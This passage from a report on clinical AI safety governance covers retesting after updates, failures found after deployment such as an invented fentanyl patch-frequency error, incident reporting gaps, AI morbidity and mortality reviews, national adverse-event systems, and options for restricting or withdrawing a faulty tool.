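| Intended use or surroundings | All entries, after clinicians review the expected outputs and severity | Entries whose expected output or severity has changed | Yes, with cases from the new setting |
| Unannounced or unknown | All entries | All closed and deferred high-severity entries | Yes |

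When the system changes, a full round of testing covers both the old and new versions, so that the team can find new failures whether or not the total has risen.

A full round after each prompt edit is affordable for the medication tool, where a program does most of the checking, but it can be too expensive for consultation notes, which need human readers. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 for each note they read. At that rate, two readings of 25 notes cost £250 and two readings of 1,000 cost £10,000, before any senior review. A manufacturer that edits its prompt every week could not keep paying for that. It could combine its edits into one release a month and run one full round on the result, although it would then be harder to tell which edit had caused a new failure.

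An urgent repair may not be able to wait for a full round of testing. If version 2.5 were already in use without the check, the team could add the check after a limited retest, because it is ordinary code and does not change the drafts. An urgent change to the prompt is riskier. The team could release it with a waiver that expires within days and complete the full round before then.

When an update is unannounced, the changed system is already in use with patients by the time the entries reopen. The practices can keep using the tool for letters where a tested control still works, such as the dose-frequency check, but should copy other high-risk drugs by hand until the retest is finished. Freezing the version would avoid most of these problems, but only while the supplier keeps the old model available. The manufacturer should find out the retirement date when it chooses the model and start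 the next full round well before then.

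## Failures found only after deployment

Even a full evaluation round misses failures, and clinicians, pharmacists and patients find them once the tool is in use. Suppose the invented practices went live on version 2.5 with the dose-frequency check on and F-014 deferred. Five months later, a community pharmacist phones one of the practices about a woman whose medication list gives her dose as a new fentanyl patch every day. The dose in the hospital letter was a new patch every three days. Fentanyl is a strong opioid, and somebody wearing three patches at once could stop breathing. The check covers only methotrexate, and none of the 400 test letters mentioned a patch.

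The call puts this failure on the manufacturer's register only if several people then do the right thing.

### How failures from real use get lost

A failure after deployment reaches the register only if somebody notices the error, suspects the tool, reports it, finds the tool's output and version while records still exist, and tells the manufacturer. If each of these five steps independently succeeded 60% of the time, about 8% of failures would reach the register.

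Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that most clinical AI tools are invisible to them. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, of whom 2,795 had had an appointment in the past year and nearly 90% of that group were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of their appointments may have involved no scribe, but patients who don't know about a scribe can't suspect it when their notes are wrong.

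Staff can also blame the wrong cause. One patient, a healthcare professional, told Healthwatch England that they had found a misdiagnosis in an AI summary and were told it was a typo. If the incident form also said "typo", a search for AI failures would miss the case. The NHS spokesman in the London diabetes case also blamed the false record on human error. At VA's Spokane hospital, clinicians could not report a queue because they did not know it existed.

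Clinicians may not report the errors they do recognise. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, 141 used an AI scribe. Of these, 45 (32%) saw errors often or always, including 20 (14%) who described errors with significant to critical implications. A doctor who corrects notes several times a day has little reason to fill in a form each time, although every corrected error is a near miss that the manufacturer could learn from. Many clinicians also don't know that the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices, already covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare* by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

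The evidence needed to investigate an error may be deleted before anyone reports it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests asking suppliers how long they keep the audio, transcripts and final outputs. If a supplier deletes audio after 30 days and the patient reads the note three months later, nobody can establish whether the scribe transcribed the speech wrongly or the doctor misspoke. Keeping recordings longer would help investigators but increase the risk to privacy, and some patients already hold back sensitive information because they don't trust what will happen to it.

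Finally, a deployer may never share its record outside its own organisation. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, found this problem with ordinary prescribing software. *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reports that hospitals often rely on informal networks to learn about each other's safety problems. HSSIB is now investigating AI scribes and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, it describes signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

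### AI Morbidity and Mortality

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they go through a bad outcome together to learn from it without assigning blame. Mui and colleagues adapt the practice for clinical AI. Their review has five steps:

1. Somebody detects an event, through a clinician's report, a chart review, monitoring or an audit. Near misses count, as do events in which the AI's role is uncertain but plausible.
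2. The clinician completes a short intake form with the tool, the user's role, the clinical situation, the input, the output, the expected safe output and the actual or possible harm.
3. Staff preserve the evidence, including the prompt, the output, the version, what the user saw on screen and any logs.
4. A panel from several disciplines reviews the event. Where possible, an investigator first reconstructs it, checking how the hospital had approved the tool for use, how the clinician actually used it and whether monitoring should have caught the problem.
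5. The panel assigns a corrective action with an owner, a deadline and a plan for follow-up.

Staff should save the evidence before anybody fills in the form, because logs can be overwritten and lost, while a clinician can still describe the event a week later.

The reconstruction is meant to find where the risk entered, anywhere from the patient's data to the clinician's final action. Mui and colleagues call this "tool-in-loop attribution". A panel can then conclude, for example, that the model made an error, the screen hid it and the practice had no pharmacist to catch it, and can assign an action to each problem.

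The panel then classifies the event in four parts. In one of the paper's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 advised on a urinary infection in a 72-year-old taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots. It recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and added that no further medication review was needed.

| Part | What it records | The warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
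| Trigger | The situation that exposed the weakness | Choosing an antibiotic for an older patient on warfarin |
| Mechanism | How the AI or the workflow produced the risk | The model failed to recognise a drug interaction |
| Clinical pathway | How this affected care | An unsuitable antibiotic and a higher risk of bleeding |
| Corrective action | What the institution will change | A fixed interaction check, a prompt to monitor clotting, and pharmacist review |

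Recording the mechanism separately from the trigger helps a team decide what to test. If an entry recorded only the trigger, the team might test the system on more patients who take warfarin. Knowing the mechanism gives them a reason to test other pairs of drugs that interact.

The evidence for the method is slight. The raters who agreed on all 20 classifications were apparently two of the authors. The classifications are also short descriptions rather than choices from a fixed list, so it is unclear how much two of them would have to differ to count as a disagreement. The five cases came from prompts that the researchers gave to language models, although each intake form names a clinician's report as the source. The exercise therefore didn't test the hardest steps, such as recovering a missing log, getting answers from a supplier or making an owner meet a deadline. No live institution took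 part, and Mui and colleagues say the method still needs testing in practice.

They recommend that the review panel be independent of the AI's developers and of the people who manage the supplier relationship, and that it have the authority to assign actions to clinical teams, IT staff and suppliers. A practice cannot order a supplier to repair its model, so the panel's authority over suppliers has to come from the contract.

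### What national systems capture

US rules require device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues analysed 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices in FDA's database. That averages little more than one event per device, which could mean that the devices are very safe or that most failures go unreported.

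A system that collects reports of individual events is poor at detecting gradual decline. Suppose a sepsis tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% over two years. It now misses 30 of every 100 patients with sepsis instead of 20, but nobody can tell which ten it would have caught before. Each missed case looks like the misses the manufacturer disclosed at the start, so there is no single malfunction to report. Detecting the decline requires tracking sensitivity over time, which is the purpose of the alarm in AEGIS.

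Recalls are another source of evidence. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a JAMA Health Forum study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

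That percentage probably overstates how early recalls happen, because the study followed devices cleared after 2022 only briefly and missed any later recalls. The total may understate how often devices failed, because the study excluded software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, and an update is the obvious way to repair software. Tinglong Dai, the lead author, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. But most AI devices reach the US market by a route that doesn't require trials, so this alone doesn't show that trials would have prevented the recalls.

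Many scribes fall outside these systems. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published guidance on their status. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with MHRA, explains that products are medical devices if they are intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to take clinical actions automatically. Some products intended only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

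The Next Web reported in August that 27 scribes were in use in England and none was regulated as a device. The guidance does not exclude all scribes from device regulation, because a product's status depends on what its maker intends it to do. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that the guidance departs from earlier NHS guidance, under which suppliers had to register a scribe as a Class I device to join the NHS registry. The US has a similar gap. Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside FDA's authority, and some outside any federal regulation.

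A scribe can make dangerous errors whether or not it is legally a device. According to The Next Web, Healthwatch England collected a case in which a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. In another case, a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. If the scribe is not a device, its maker has no duty under device law to report such errors. England's two clinical safety standards still apply, and the joint letter tells hospital boards to make sure incident reporting is clear, but this leaves most of the work to deployers.

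### Why reports don't give an error rate

Healthwatch England received 44 stories through a survey that anyone could choose to answer. A single story can prove that an error happens, which is enough to open a register entry, but the stories can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

To turn reports into a rate, a team needs to know how often people used the tool and what share of errors they reported:

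*Error rate = reports ÷ (uses × share of errors reported)*

Suppose scribe A has 12 error reports from 600,000 consultations and scribe B has 3 from 30,000. B has fewer reports, but its reporting rate is five times A's (10 per 100,000 consultations against 2). If A's users report 40% of errors and B's report 5%, the true error rates are 5 and 200 per 100,000, so B's is 40 times A's. A hospital that trains its staff to report errors will also see its number of reports rise while the tool stays the same.

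Deployers can easily count how often a tool is used. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes recommends that they monitor usage as well as errors, and collect and analyse data independently of the manufacturer. The share of errors that are reported is harder to measure, because someone has to look for the unreported ones.

The invented practices can do this for the fentanyl error. Since go-live, they have handled 100 letters that mention a patch. A pharmacist compares every draft with its letter and finds four with the wrong frequency. Clinicians had corrected one before filing it, but the other three are in patients' records, including the list that prompted the call. The error rate is therefore 4%, with a plausible range of about 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate matters less than correcting the other two records and phoning those patients, which the practices can now do.

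### Restrict, roll back, warn or withdraw

Stopping a tool that is already in use changes care, whereas blocking a version before deployment leaves care as it was. Staff who used to copy medication lists may have moved to other work, and they will make mistakes of their own if they suddenly have to start again.

At the rates in the example, the practices would handle about 240 patch letters a year and get about ten wrong drafts. The manufacturer expects the repair to take four weeks. The practices have four options:

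| Action | What happens | Cost over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The software holds back any letter that mentions a patch, and staff copy it by hand | About 18 letters to copy; the filter may miss an unfamiliar brand name |
| Roll back | The practices return to version 2.4 | About 62 more faulty lists; nobody knows whether 2.4 makes the same error |
| Warn | Clinicians get a notice about patches | Little staff time; an average of 0.7 wrong drafts, each of which a clinician must catch |
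| Withdraw | The practices switch the tool off | About 3,100 letters to copy, or 256 hours at five minutes each |

Restriction is clearly the best option here. It removes nearly all of the danger and requires copying only about 18 letters, and the practices can add a warning in case the filter misses one. Rolling back would be sensible only if the supplier still offered the older model and testers had first run patch letters through version 2.4.

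Restriction works for patch letters because ordinary code can recognise them. If a scribe sometimes leaves out what a patient said about chest pain, no filter can pick out the affected notes in advance. The remaining options are to warn clinicians, which relies on review that may be weak, or to roll back or withdraw the tool for everyone. Withdrawal is easier to justify when the failure could kill, when nobody can tell which patients it will affect and when staff can still do the work safely by hand. If the tool has replaced a service that no longer exists, sudden withdrawal could do more harm than the failure.

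These decisions need to be quick, so someone must already have the authority to make them when a problem appears. Joyce and colleagues want health systems to have plans for pausing, refining or decommissioning a tool in an emergency. For the medication tool, such a plan could let the practices' clinical safety officer restrict it on the day of a credible high-severity report, without waiting for anyone to reproduce the error. Unnecessary restrictions would then be common, but each would cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. Withdrawing the tool could require a second signature, and so could lifting a restriction, since the pressure to return to normal use is much like the pressure to release a tool.

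Regulators could also restrict a model at first and relax the limits later. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended staged authorisation in September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would be used under close supervision and tight limits, then gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated. Limited use exposes fewer patients to an unknown failure, but it takes longer to reveal a rare one. At a single practice with 24 patch letters a year, an error affecting 4% of them would appear about once a year.

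### Proposals for shared reporting

A second practice that uses version 2.5 can learn about the fentanyl error only if the first practice or the manufacturer reports it. Several groups have proposed ways to make such reporting routine.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose an adverse event reporting system for AI in general, modelled on those for medicines and transport. Reporting would be mandatory for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary for the rest. They warn that a broad or vague reporting duty could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor reports.

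In the invented practices, version 2.5 produces about 800 faulty lists a year. At ten minutes each, reporting them all would take 133 hours, while reporting only the 25 or so with a wrong methotrexate or patch frequency would take about four. But clinicians often disagree about severity grades, so if only severe events had to be reported, reporters would need clear examples of what counts.

Joyce and colleagues recommend adding an AI flag to hospitals' existing incident forms and having someone with AI expertise review the flagged reports. This costs much less than a separate system. A flag doesn't help when the reporter doesn't know AI was involved, so they also recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, which a reviewer could check against each report.

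The UK commission's proposals would go further, letting the public search for adverse incidents involving particular AI devices and giving MHRA stronger enforcement powers. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission wants a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the law. A duty to report decline would close the gap in event-based systems, but only if manufacturers also had to measure performance. The proposals cover medical devices, so they might not apply to an AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises. The government has promised a formal response.

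Fear of liability is harder to address than workload. NHS England warns in its scribe guidance that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims arising from AI products, and a failure report is evidence that the organisation knew about the failure. In the United States, reviews conducted within a qualifying patient safety system can receive legal protection, which Mui and colleagues hope will encourage candour. Hospitals can get this protection through a patient safety organisation, such as the one run by the non-profit ECRI. But the protection also limits what patients and other hospitals can learn. It would be reasonable to protect the panel's discussion but share the failure itself, with the version, the severity and the control.

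Confidentiality can make these errors hard to share, because the input that triggered the error is often a patient's record and the prompt may be a trade secret. A failure register can partly solve this. The manufacturer can write a synthetic letter with an invented patient and the same patch instruction, then run it several hundred times on version 2.5. If the error appears, the letter can go to every practice and into the next evaluation round without revealing anything about the woman whose list was wrong. If the error never appears, something else in the original letter probably contributed to it, and the practice and manufacturer will have to investigate that letter under a confidentiality agreement.

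Deployers can ask for some of this without waiting for legislation. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and address new risks, including when the supplier updates the model. The contract could also require the manufacturer to send every customer each new high-severity entry within a few days, whichever practice found the error.
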